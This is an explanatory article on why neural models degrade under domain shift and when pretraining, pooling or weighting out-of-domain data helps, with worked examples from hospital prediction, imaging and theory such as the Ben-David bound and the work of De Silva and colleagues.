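# Why neural models trained on one domain degrade in another, and what pretraining on pooled data from other domains can repair

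## Domains, distribution shift and the ways to use data from elsewhere

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights, and training is the process that sets them. Take a network that reads chest X-rays. Each training example pairs an input x, the image, with a label y, pneumonia or no pneumonia, and a loss function measures how far the network's output f(x) lies from the right label. Standard training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation, searches for the weights that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

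average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This formula includes only cases in the training set. If new cases come from the same source as the training examples, a low average over a large sample is good evidence that error on the new cases will also be low. Developers check this by holding back part of their data as a test set. If the new cases come from somewhere else, the network may still do well, but neither the training procedure nor the test set gives any reason to expect it.

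Accuracy can fall sharply in a new domain. For *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a standard network to spot tumour tissue in microscope slides from several hospitals. It was right on 93.2% of held-back slides from those hospitals and on 70.3% of slides from a hospital outside the training set. They chose datasets with large drops and left out others where a change of setting did little harm, so this result doesn't show the average drop. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a broader review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data.

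A domain is a setting that produces data with its own statistical regularities, such as one hospital, one language or one type of robot. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, acknowledge that the word has no consistent definition in language research and define it as a joint probability distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each combination of input and label occurs. The target domain is the one in which the model is meant to be used, and data from any other domain is out-of-domain data. A distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data the model is used on.

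### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) equals both P(x) × P(y given x) and P(y) × P(x given y). The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies this using hospitals from eICU, a database of American intensive-care stays. A model trained at a hospital with roughly average patients is applied to two others, one with younger patients and more African American patients, and one with older patients. If an 80-year-old with given readings has the same risk at every hospital, only the mix of patients differs. The model can still do worse, because networks learn the relation well only where training examples are plentiful, and so predict poorly for the kinds of patients the first hospital rarely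 saw. A network that had learned the true relation for every possible patient would not have this problem.

In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but examples of each label look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the same model flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably higher, because the model learned August's low rate and leans towards "healthy" in doubtful cases.

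As an invented example of recovering the rate, suppose the model flags half of the sick and 0.05% of the healthy, and so flags about 0.1% of patients in August. If the disease looks the same in January, those two percentages still hold, and the model can flag 5% of patients only if about 10% are sick. At these rates, if a shadow on the film is 20 times as likely with pneumonia as without, then by Bayes' rule a patient with that shadow has about a 2% chance of pneumonia in August and a 69% chance in January.

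In a concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Between hospitals, the cause is often missing from the records. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) points to differing standards of care and to unrecorded factors such as genetic alterations, so two patients with identical records can face different risks at different centres.

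In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) argue that shifts in healthcare data are usually mixtures of these categories, and that the same statistical pattern can have several causes that need different remedies. In their invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. The inputs there look different, so investigators apply the usual correction for covariate shift, giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the second hospital's monitoring equipment produces different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to recalibrate the measurements.

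The type of data hints at which kind of shift to expect. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shifts prevail in images, where people label consistently, while changes in the relation between input and label (concept shifts) prevail in tables, where important columns are often missing. Most hospital records are tables. The difference matters when borrowing data, because a model trained on outside records still learns the right relation under a covariate shift but learns a partly wrong one under a concept shift. Lipton and colleagues point out that adapting a model from unlabelled target data is impossible without some assumption about what the two domains share.

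### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a link between input and label that holds in the training data but not in the target domain. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a clear example at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with inverted colours and distinctive printed text. A network trained to identify which department an image came from classified all 6,254 test images correctly.

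Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department. A network trained to detect pneumonia can therefore lower its average loss slightly by using the marks the machine leaves on the image, and the loss function has no term that favours using the lungs instead. The clue is useless at a hospital with only one make of machine, and misleading at one where the sicker patients are scanned with the other make. Zech and colleagues showed that this clue was available, but not that their pneumonia detector relied on it.

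A held-back test set from the same hospital cannot expose the problem because its images carry the same marks, and more training data from that hospital does not help. Data from other hospitals might help if the marks there are related to disease differently, which is one of the main hopes behind pooling. But pooling can also introduce a new spurious correlation. When one hospital in the pool has far more disease than another, anything that identifies the hospital becomes correlated with disease.

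### Five strategies for a hospital with 200 records

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which of its inpatients will die within two weeks. It has 200 labelled records of its own and access to 50,000 from other hospitals. *Deep Multi-Modal Transfer Learning for Augmented Patient Acuity Assessment* describes a project with an even larger imbalance, which had 51 stays in specially equipped intensive-care rooms and could draw on 48,400 conventional stays.

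The hospital can train on its 200 records alone, which gives a single-domain model. This avoids distribution shift as long as the hospital does not change, but it assumes that 200 records are enough. If one patient in ten dies, the network has only 20 deaths to learn from, and a network with thousands of weights can easily fit those 20 using coincidental details of those patients.

A hospital can use another hospital's model unchanged. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model has had no training examples from the target domain; few-shot means that it has had a handful. Zero-shot use assumes that both hospitals record the same things in the same way and that the relation between records and deaths is the same at both. That is a strong assumption, but using the outside model can still work better than training on local data. In *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection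 in Head Computed Tomography* (2025), a network fine-tuned on only 1,120 local scans did worse on that local dataset than the version from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. The difference was largest for two kinds of bleeding with especially imbalanced numbers of positive and negative cases.

The hospital can also train one model on all 50,200 records. Its own patients then contribute only 0.4% of the average loss, so training will fit them worse if that makes the fit to everyone else slightly better. Pooling works if the same relation between inputs and outcomes holds at every hospital. It can also work if the inputs reveal enough about the hospital for the network to predict differently for its patients, though the same information can lead the network to learn spurious correlations.

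In pretraining, the network trains on the 50,000 outside records. Fine-tuning then continues from the resulting weights, using the 200 local records. This assumes less than pooling does, because the relation between records and deaths may differ between hospitals as long as they share intermediate patterns, such as the way kidney function and blood pressure move together in a deteriorating patient. Fine-tuning on the 200 records then only has to adjust the last part of the calculation.

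How much a model gains from pretraining on outside data and then fine-tuning locally depends on how scarce the local data is. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* tested a small neural network that predicted sepsis four hours ahead. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). At the target hospital, the model trained elsewhere scored 0.86 without changes, one trained locally scored 0.92, and one pretrained elsewhere and then fine-tuned scored 0.93. The fine-tuned model's AUC was only 0.01 higher than the local model's, and its accuracy was lower, at 0.78 against 0.84.

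*PULSE-ICU* (2025) reports a clearer benefit. On every outside dataset except eICU, its pretrained model needed only 30% of the target data to beat a model trained from scratch on all of it. However, when the whole target dataset was available, the fine-tuned models in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) only came close to the performance of models trained on that dataset alone.

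Finally, the hospital can train in stages, for example by pretraining on all 50,000 records, then on the few thousand from hospitals of similar size and type, then on its own 200. This is called hierarchical pretraining, and it draws on vision and language research. It also assumes that someone can tell which outside domains are closer to the target, and that each stage learns something the next can use.

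Each further round of training can make a model lose earlier abilities, which is called forgetting. Fine-tuning on 200 records changes weights learned from the 50,000, and the new average loss doesn't penalize the model for losing what it learned from them. For this hospital, forgetting would matter most for rare kinds of patient who appear in the pool but not among the 200. One precaution is to freeze most of the network. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, fine-tuned only the final layer of their mortality model for seven Toronto hospitals. When they updated the model over time, longer training led to both forgetting and overfitting.

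Out-of-domain data can also make results on the target domain worse than they would be without it, which is called negative transfer. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* trained the same network on different combinations of chest X-rays. Adding images from a second institution did not change its score on familiar data, but adding images from another manufacturer's device cut the score by up to 8%. The device mattered more than the institution here, so sorting data by hospital alone could miss the relevant difference.

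### The drop and the gap

Two common measures describe the effect of a domain shift. The drop is a model's test score in its source domain minus its score in the target domain. The gap is the score of a model trained on the target domain minus the score of the outside model, with both tested in the target domain. Calderon and colleagues call these the source drop and the target drop, and illustrate them with a model that scores 90 in its source domain and 75 in two other domains, a drop of 15 in each. If models trained on those two domains would score 80 and 70 in them, the gaps are 5 and −5. In the second domain, the outside model does better than the local one, and its score drops because the domain is harder.

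The two measures can rank results in opposite orders. Zech and colleagues trained one pneumonia model on data from Mount Sinai and another on data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then measured each model's AUC on data from both hospitals.

| Model from | Moved to | Score at home | Score after the move | Local model's score there | Drop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
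| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.055 | 0.107 |

The Mount Sinai model transferred worse than the NIH model when measured by the drop, but much better when measured by the gap. Its gap may be close to zero, since the confidence intervals of the two scores at NIH overlap. The drop and the gap differ by 0.052 for each model, which is the difference between the two models' home scores. The drop is the larger measure for the Mount Sinai model, and the gap is the larger one for the NIH model.

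A buyer can use the drop to judge whether a model will do as well on local data as its developers reported. The gap shows whether training on local data would produce a better model, and it is a closer measure of the effect of the shift itself. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a network that finds heads of wheat in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions and is harder to pick out there, so scores would fall in those regions even for a model trained on them.

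Measuring the gap requires labelling enough target data to train the local model, so much published work reports only the drop. The fall from 93.2% to 70.3% in the tumour example is also a drop. Calderon and colleagues measured both the drop and the gap across more than 14,000 shifts in seven language tasks. For fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty between domains accounted for 27% to 96% of the variation in the drop, depending on the task, and for 2% to 60% of the variation in the gap.

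Pooled models also need to be tested on each domain separately, because a pooled test set can inflate their scores. Zech and colleagues' pooled model scored 0.931 on a mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% against 1.2% at NIH) that ranking the mixed images by hospital alone scored 0.861.

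For the hospital with 200 records, the gap also depends on which local model the outside model is compared with. The outside model may well beat one trained on those 200 records, but it would probably lose to one trained on 50,000 local records, which the hospital doesn't have. Negative transfer refers to the first comparison, so a model can perform much worse at the hospital than it did where it was trained and still be the best one the hospital can get.

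## Theory of when data from another domain lowers error and when it raises it

When a hospital with 200 records of its own adds 50,000 from other hospitals, the added records reduce the influence of chance, because coincidences largely cancel out in a sample that large. They also introduce bias, because they describe different patients, and adding more of them does not remove it. Most of the theory concerns which effect is larger.

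### A limit on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result on the subject. It covers models that answer yes or no, and it holds for every model h in the class from which the developer chooses:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the share of cases that h gets wrong in the domain that supplied the training data. A held-out test set gives a good estimate of it.

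The divergence measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains, and estimating it takes no labels. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair of models. Disagreement matters because two models can agree on almost every source patient but disagree on many target patients, and it is then impossible to tell from the source data which of them is right for the target.

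The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source error and target error that a single model in the class can achieve. It can be small under a covariate shift, because one model can be right in both domains, but it is larger under a concept shift, because no single model fits both. Measuring λ requires labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough of that would not need the source data.

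To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. Wherever h is wrong about a target case, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on target inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source inputs by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since the source and target errors of h* sum to λ.

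Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients at the outside hospitals, half the divergence is 0.08, and λ is 0.06. Adding these shows that the model is wrong about at most 24% of patients at the new hospital, though the true figure could be far lower.

### Why the limit is loose for large networks

A common way to estimate the divergence is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it is always right. This estimate is a lower bound, so it can show that the divergence is large but not that it is small.

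Large networks are very good at telling domains apart, and Zech and colleagues' network never confused X-rays from the wards with those from the emergency department. If the wards are the source and the emergency department is the target, the estimated divergence is therefore 2. Half of that is added to the limit on target error, which puts the limit above 100%. A pneumonia model from the wards might still work well in the emergency department, because it may not use the marks that distinguish the two. The divergence counts every difference that some pair of models in the class could respond to, even if training would never produce those models. A larger network lowers λ because it can recognise the domain and fit a different rule in each, but the same ability raises the divergence.

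Estimating the divergence from a finite sample loosens the bound further, by adding a term that grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models in a class can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues classified Amazon product reviews with linear classifiers, whose VC dimension was only 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, the extra term is about 9.7 at 95% confidence, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Lowering the term to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

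They used the bound to rank sources instead. With clothing reviews as the target, training on sources with a larger estimated divergence gave higher target error. Ranking sources is probably the best use of the bound, though a ranking doesn't show whether a particular source will help or harm.

Applied researchers still cite the bound as a justification. *Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development*, a 2026 paper on pretraining with survey data from 43 countries, assumes that the divergence between countries is small because the same biology governs child development everywhere. Shared biology suggests that inputs relate to outcomes in the same way across countries, which would make λ small. But the divergence depends on the inputs, and survey populations differ a great deal between countries. The pretrained model reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.79 with 50 target samples, but this result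 doesn't test the assumption.

### When to drop the outside data

Ben-David and colleagues also asked how to combine n labelled target examples with m source examples. They considered training that minimises

α × average loss on target data + (1 − α) × average loss on source data

With α = 1, training ignores the source data. Ordinary pooling corresponds to α = n/(n + m). Leaving out constants, their limit on the target error depends on α through

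√V × √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m) + (1 − α) × A

where V is the VC dimension and A combines half the divergence, its sampling term and λ. The first part is the cost of chance, and it is smallest when every example counts equally. The second part is the cost of bias, and it shrinks as weight moves to the target data.

The best α is 1 once n reaches V/A². Below that number, it is

α = n/(n + m) × (1 + m/√((V/A²)(n + m) − nm))

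For values close to those of the review data (V = 1,601 and A = 0.715), the switch comes at about 3,130 target examples. Beyond that point, according to the theory, it is better to drop the source data, even if there is an infinite amount of it. Biased data can only reduce error to some level above the minimum, so it stops helping once the target data alone does better.

With those same values, a hospital with 50,000 outside records minimises an upper limit on its error by giving its own records 2% of the total weight when it has 200 of them, 28% when it has 2,000, and 77% when it has 3,000. At 200, each of its own records counts about five times as much as an outside one. Other weights may give a lower actual error.

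Grangier and Iter (2021), in *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion for models that predict text. With enough outside text and a large enough network, the loss on target text is at most the target text's unpredictability plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra loss from predicting target text with the outside domain's true probabilities. Adding more outside text does not reduce this extra loss. The error from having too little target text shrinks as the target set grows, so at some size training on target text alone gives a lower loss.

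### Error that falls and then rises

*The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) showed that the actual error can fall at first and then rise above its starting level as more samples from another domain are added to an ordinary training set. Neither argument above describes this change.

Their simplest example has one measurement per case and two equally common classes. In the target domain, the measurement averages −μ in one class and +μ in the other, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ around each average. The best threshold for separating the classes is 0. In the outside domain, both averages are higher by Δ, so the best threshold is Δ. A learner that isn't given each sample's domain sets the threshold halfway between the two class averages in the combined data.

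With n target samples and m outside samples, a fraction m/(n + m) of the data is shifted by Δ. The threshold is therefore off by mΔ/(n + m) on average, which is its bias. Each class average rests on (n + m)/2 samples and so has variance 2σ²/(n + m). Taking the midpoint of two independent averages halves that, to σ²/(n + m). The expected squared error of the threshold is the squared bias plus the variance:

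m²Δ²/(n + m)² + σ²/(n + m)

The table shows this for n = 100, σ = 10 and Δ = 1.6, settings that De Silva and colleagues use. Its last column gives the error when the learner knows which samples come from the other domain and weights the two groups separately, as explained below.

| Outside samples (m) | Squared bias | Variance | Pooled error | Error with separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
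| 24 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 1.47 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.09 | 2.21 | 0.73 |

The first few outside samples add little bias to the average but reduce its noise. Each later sample reduces the noise less, while the bias keeps growing towards Δ.

The slope of the error with respect to m has the same sign as 2nmΔ² − σ²(n + m), which is negative at m = 0. If 2nΔ² is at most σ², the slope is negative for every m, so the error never rises. Otherwise the error is lowest at m = nσ²/(2nΔ² − σ²), or about 24 here. If Δ² is greater than σ²/n, the error returns to its starting value at m = σ²/(Δ² − σ²/n), or about 64 here.

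For n = 100 and σ = 10, more outside data always lowers the error if the shift is at most about 0.71. With a shift between 0.71 and 1, the error falls and then rises, but stays below its value with local data alone. With a shift above 1, enough outside data always raises the error above that value. The boundary is at 1 because the squared error is σ²/n = 1 with only local data and approaches Δ² with unlimited outside data. Pooling with unlimited outside data therefore helps only if the outside answer is closer to the truth than the local estimate typically is.

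Outside data helps less when the target set is larger. With 1,000 target samples and the same shift, the best number of outside samples is about 20, and they lower the error by only 1%. Adding 1,000 outside samples instead makes the error about seven times as large.

Outside data barely changes the classification error in this example. De Silva and colleagues set μ to 5, so the classes overlap heavily and even the perfect threshold misclassifies 30.85% of cases. (Their printed formula for this error assumes σ = 1, so μ and Δ must first be divided by σ.) The formula gives an error rate of 30.94% without outside data, 30.93% with 24 outside samples and 31.05% with 1,000. They mark the minimum at 28 samples, but the error is practically the same at 24. The example proves that the error can fall and then rise, but it is little evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

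De Silva and colleagues also compared the true error with the Ben-David bound. With 100 target samples and no outside data, the bound is about 2.5 at 95% confidence, while the true error is 0.31. The bound also doesn't fall and rise with the true error. So it can be uninformative even for a model with a single threshold.

### The same pattern in image networks

De Silva and colleagues then trained small image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One task was to tell birds from cats, with rotated pictures of birds and cats as the outside data. When the rotation was slight, adding more outside pictures kept lowering the error. At 60° and 135°, the error fell and then rose, and was higher with 20 outside pictures per target picture than with fewer. Blurring had a similar effect when the task was to tell frogs from horses. Slightly blurred pictures lowered the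 error, but as more strongly blurred pictures were added, the error fell and then rose.

The pattern also appeared when sketches were added to a training set of ten photographs per class. It was weaker or absent when there were many target samples, as the threshold example would suggest. It did not appear for every shift. When CIFAR-10 was the target and the outside pictures came from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, adding more outside pictures kept lowering the error, though more slowly than adding CIFAR-10 pictures did.

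One experiment tested whether pretraining prevents the harm. The target task was again birds against cats, with 100 target pictures, and the outside samples were pictures of ships and trucks. The network was pretrained on 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats, then fine-tuned on the target and outside pictures together. Pretraining lowered the error overall, but the error still grew as the share of ships and trucks increased. Neither cropping and flipping the training pictures nor tuning the training settings on a clean set of target pictures stopped this. A developer unaware of the problem would not have such a clean set.

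The unsuitable samples in this experiment were in the fine-tuning data, so the result is evidence that pretraining can't be relied on to make up for a mislabelled or mixed local dataset. Such mixtures are easy to overlook, as with the X-rays from another manufacturer's device that lowered a model's score. The result doesn't count against a hospital pretraining on outside records and then fine-tuning only on its own.

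### Weighting the two groups separately

In the threshold example, the harm comes from treating all samples alike. With 1,000 outside samples and 100 local ones, pooling gives the outside data 91% of the weight. Suppose that the learner instead estimates one threshold from each group and then averages the two. The local estimate has an expected squared error of σ²/n = 1.00. The outside estimate has σ²/m + Δ² = 2.66. The errors of the two estimates are independent apart from the fixed shift, so with a weight w on the local estimate the expected squared error is

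w² × 1.00 + (1 − w)² × 2.66

The error is lowest at w = 2.66/3.66, or about 0.73, where it is also about 0.73. That is lower than the error from using local data alone (1.00) or from pooling (2.21). With the right weights, more outside data never raises the error, as the table's last column shows.

The best weight on the outside estimate also never falls to exactly zero, which seems to conflict with Ben-David and colleagues' advice to drop the source data. The results differ because bias raises their upper bound in proportion to the weight on the source data, but raises the squared error in proportion to the square of that weight, so the bias from a very small weight adds almost no error. Similarly, De Silva and colleagues found that the best weight on the target data for image networks was often very close to 1 but never exactly 1. The difference matters little in practice because such a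 small weight on the source data reduces error only marginally.

Training the image networks with well-chosen weights removed the harm. When outside pictures far outnumber target pictures, a randomly chosen training batch contains very few target pictures, so De Silva and colleagues filled half or three quarters of each batch with target pictures. They say the method's practical value is limited because the developer must know which samples come from outside and must have separate target data for choosing the weight. Hospitals can often identify outside samples, since records usually show where they came from, but setting aside separate target data is harder with only 200 records.

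The ideal weight depends on Δ, which the learner has to know or estimate. In the example, the obvious estimate is the difference between the two thresholds, but its standard error is about 1.05 and the true shift is only 1.6. Any rule that estimates the shift from these same samples and beats the local estimate when the domains are close must do worse than the local estimate at some other distances.

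With several sources, the developer has to choose a weight for each. *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that trains a model for each of many possible mixtures of the sources and keeps the one that does best on the labelled target data. Compared with knowing the best mixture, this adds an error of roughly √(p/n) for p sources and n target labels, and the paper proves that no method can avoid an added error of this size in general. Ignoring constants, the added error is 0.22 for ten hospitals and 200 labels, and 0.10 for two groups of hospitals with the same number of labels. A small hospital may therefore do better to weight a few groups than to weight every hospital separately.

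Other methods have weaker guarantees for small samples. *Mixture Weight Estimation and Model Prediction in Multi-source Multi-target Domain Adaptation* (Deng, Kuzborskij and Mahdavi, 2023) searches for the weights that minimise an upper bound on target error. Because the search is difficult, the paper guarantees only that it reaches a point where small changes bring no improvement, which may not be the best point. *Sufficiency-Principled Transfer Learning via Model Averaging* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2025) averages linear regressions fitted to different sets of sources. It proves that the weight on unhelpful sets shrinks to zero as the data grow, which protects against negative transfer in large samples.

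### Partial pooling

Statisticians have long handled a similar problem by partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the group has little data. Suppose that the best threshold varies between hospitals with standard deviation τ, and that a large pool has already fixed the average. The weight on a hospital's own estimate is then

τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

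This is the formula for separate weights with unlimited outside data, except that the typical squared shift τ² replaces the unknown Δ². If τ = 1.6 and σ = 10, a hospital's own data gets a weight of 0.34 with 20 samples, 0.72 with 100 and 0.96 with 1,000.

With many hospitals, a statistician can estimate τ from the spread of their results, which is much easier than estimating a single hospital's shift from its own few samples. The method assumes that the new hospital is typical of the group. A children's hospital added to a pool of general hospitals could have a shift far larger than τ, and partial pooling would then pull its estimate too far towards the average.

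*Pretraining and the Lasso* (Craig, Pilanci and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for models with many inputs. The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The method fits one lasso to all groups together, then another for each group. A number α between 0 and 1 controls how much each group's model takes from the first model. Each group's fit starts from (1 − α) times the first model's prediction and learns what is left over. It also multiplies the penalty by 1/α for any input that the first model left out. At α = 0 the result is close to a pooled model, and at α = 1 it is a separate model for each group. The method chooses α by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing.

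A test on 714 patients with three kinds of cancer used the activity of 2,000 genes to predict how long they would stay free of disease. The scores are C-indices, the chance that a model ranks two patients in the right order (0.5 is guessing).

| Cancer | Patients | Pooled model | Separate model | Pretrained lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Prostate | 384 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
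| Stomach | 258 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| All together | 714 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

For prostate cancer, the pooled model did worse than guessing, and the pretrained lasso avoided that loss. The large gain for pancreatic cancer is much less certain than it looks, because the test set held only a fifth of the patients, including about 14 with that cancer. The pooled model also scored higher on all patients together than on any one cancer, much as Zech and colleagues' pooled pneumonia model did on mixed X-rays.

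Craig and colleagues also simulated groups that had no relevant inputs in common. Pretraining on the other groups neither helped nor hurt, probably because cross-validation can move α towards 1 when the first model is useless.

They compare the procedure to mixed-effects models, the usual statistical tool for partial pooling, which separate effects common to all the data from those specific to individual cases. They also describe it as a simple Bayesian procedure in which the first model supplies the prior expectation for the second.

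### Short fine-tuning as a compromise

A neural network has no single α to set, but Grangier and Iter argue that the number of fine-tuning steps plays a similar role. Each step can change the weights only by a limited amount, so

distance from the pretrained weights ≤ learning rate × number of steps × largest update

After a few steps of fine-tuning, the network is still close to the solution for the outside data. If its loss changes smoothly with its weights, it still performs almost as well on that data. After many steps, it fits the target data. Fine-tuning is therefore a form of regularisation, a restriction that stops a model from fitting a small sample too closely. A single run passes through the whole range of compromises between the two datasets, and the developer can stop where the loss on held-back target data is lowest. Freezing some of the weights is the extreme case, since those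 weights cannot change at all.

In the threshold example, suppose training starts from the threshold estimated on 1,000 outside samples, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the local estimate. The expected squared error is 2.66 at the start. After 12 steps, the outside estimate still has 28% of the weight, and the error is 0.73, almost exactly the best possible. After 100 steps, the outside estimate has practically no influence, and the error has risen to 1.00, the same as for the local estimate alone. Stopping at the right step has the same effect as choosing the right weight, and it requires the same knowledge of the shift or some held-back target data.

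*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports simulations in which a stronger model was fine-tuned on labels from a weaker one. When fine-tuning ran long, the stronger model copied the weaker one's systematic errors and lost the benefit of pretraining.

### How pretraining shapes fine-tuning

A threshold has only one local solution, so long fine-tuning removes the effect of the starting point. A large network has many more weights than a small target set can determine, so many combinations of weights fit that set perfectly. Pretraining can affect which combination fine-tuning reaches, even if fine-tuning continues until the training error is zero.

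*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses pretraining and fine-tuning in diagonal linear networks. These compute a weighted sum of the inputs, as linear regression does, but build each coefficient by multiplying weights from two layers. Among the coefficients that fit the target data, fine-tuning selects those that minimise a penalty whose form depends on how large the weights in each layer were before pretraining.

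At one extreme, the penalty is the sum of each squared new coefficient divided by the size of the pretrained one. A new coefficient of 1 then adds 0.5 to the penalty if the pretrained coefficient was 2, but 10 if it was 0.1. Fine-tuning therefore reuses the inputs that mattered in pretraining and mostly avoids others. At a second extreme, the penalty is the sum of absolute values, as in the lasso. Fine-tuning then favours a small number of inputs, regardless of whether pretraining used them. At a third, the penalty is the sum of squares, and fine-tuning favours neither the inputs used in pretraining nor a small number of inputs. Pretraining then has no useful effect, even if the network learned its first task perfectly.

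Anguita and colleagues proved that no choice of initial weights gives both the preference for reuse and the preference for few inputs at full strength, though a mixture is possible. A strong preference for reuse works best when the target task uses all the inputs that mattered in pretraining. If the task uses only a small part of them, it's better to give up some reuse for a stronger preference for few inputs. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layer shifts the balance toward few inputs. It can also help when the pretraining data was limited, because fine-tuning then has more freedom to correct what the network learned imperfectly.

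A test of the theory used an ordinary image network, pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on two others, and repeated this for 50 random choices of classes. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers improved the fine-tuned network, as the theory predicts, although the ranking of individual settings was not always consistent. The test did not control how many features the tasks used or shared, so it supports the theory's prediction about initial weights more than its account of which tasks benefit.

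*Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (Boharon and Dar, 2026) studies a regression that stays close to several pretrained models at once. Using more models can turn negative transfer into a benefit, because the models' individual differences from the target average out. Averaging works only partly when each model has more coefficients than training examples. A model with 1,000 coefficients and 250 examples, for instance, recovers on average only a quarter of each coefficient's true value. Because every such model errs in the same direction, averaging more of them does not remove the error. Correcting for the known shrinkage removes it, but in this example the correction can help only with more than five models.

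The result depends on the source tasks differing from the target in independent, random ways, and hospitals may not differ like that. If all the outside hospitals are large teaching hospitals and the target is a small rural one, they probably differ from it in the same direction, like the common shift Δ in the threshold example. Adding more large teaching hospitals would then not average out the shared difference.

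*LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2026) splits error into a part due to the difference between the pretraining data and the target, and a part left by fine-tuning. The first is fixed once the pretraining data is chosen, while the second shrinks as target data accumulates. Even poorly matched pretraining can therefore lead to a good model with enough target data, though by then the pretraining may contribute little.

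All of this theory covers either a single round of pretraining before fine-tuning or several pretrained models used side by side. None of it shows when an intermediate round on more similar data would help, which is the central question for hierarchical pretraining. Craig and colleagues mention that their method can have more than two steps, and Dominé (2026), in slides that share the title of Anguita and colleagues' paper, lists learning across a sequence of tasks as future work. The new theory also doesn't cover fine-tuning data that contains unnoticed outside samples, a case in which De Silva and colleagues found that pretraining did not prevent harm.

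## Hospital models moved to new sites and trained on several sites

Hospitals offer the best record of what happens when a model moves between domains, because many collect similar data on similar patients and some have released it for research. Testing a model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data is called external validation. Most such tests report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the AUC used above.

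### The drop at a new hospital

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict when intensive-care patients would deteriorate. Only 84 of them (14.7%) included a test at an outside hospital, though the share rose from 7.1% in 2018 to 23.9% in 2022. AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital on average (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). For a model that scores 0.85 at its original hospital, that drop is about a tenth of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 for about half of the models and by 0.391 for the worst, but it rose by more than 0.05 for about one in twenty.

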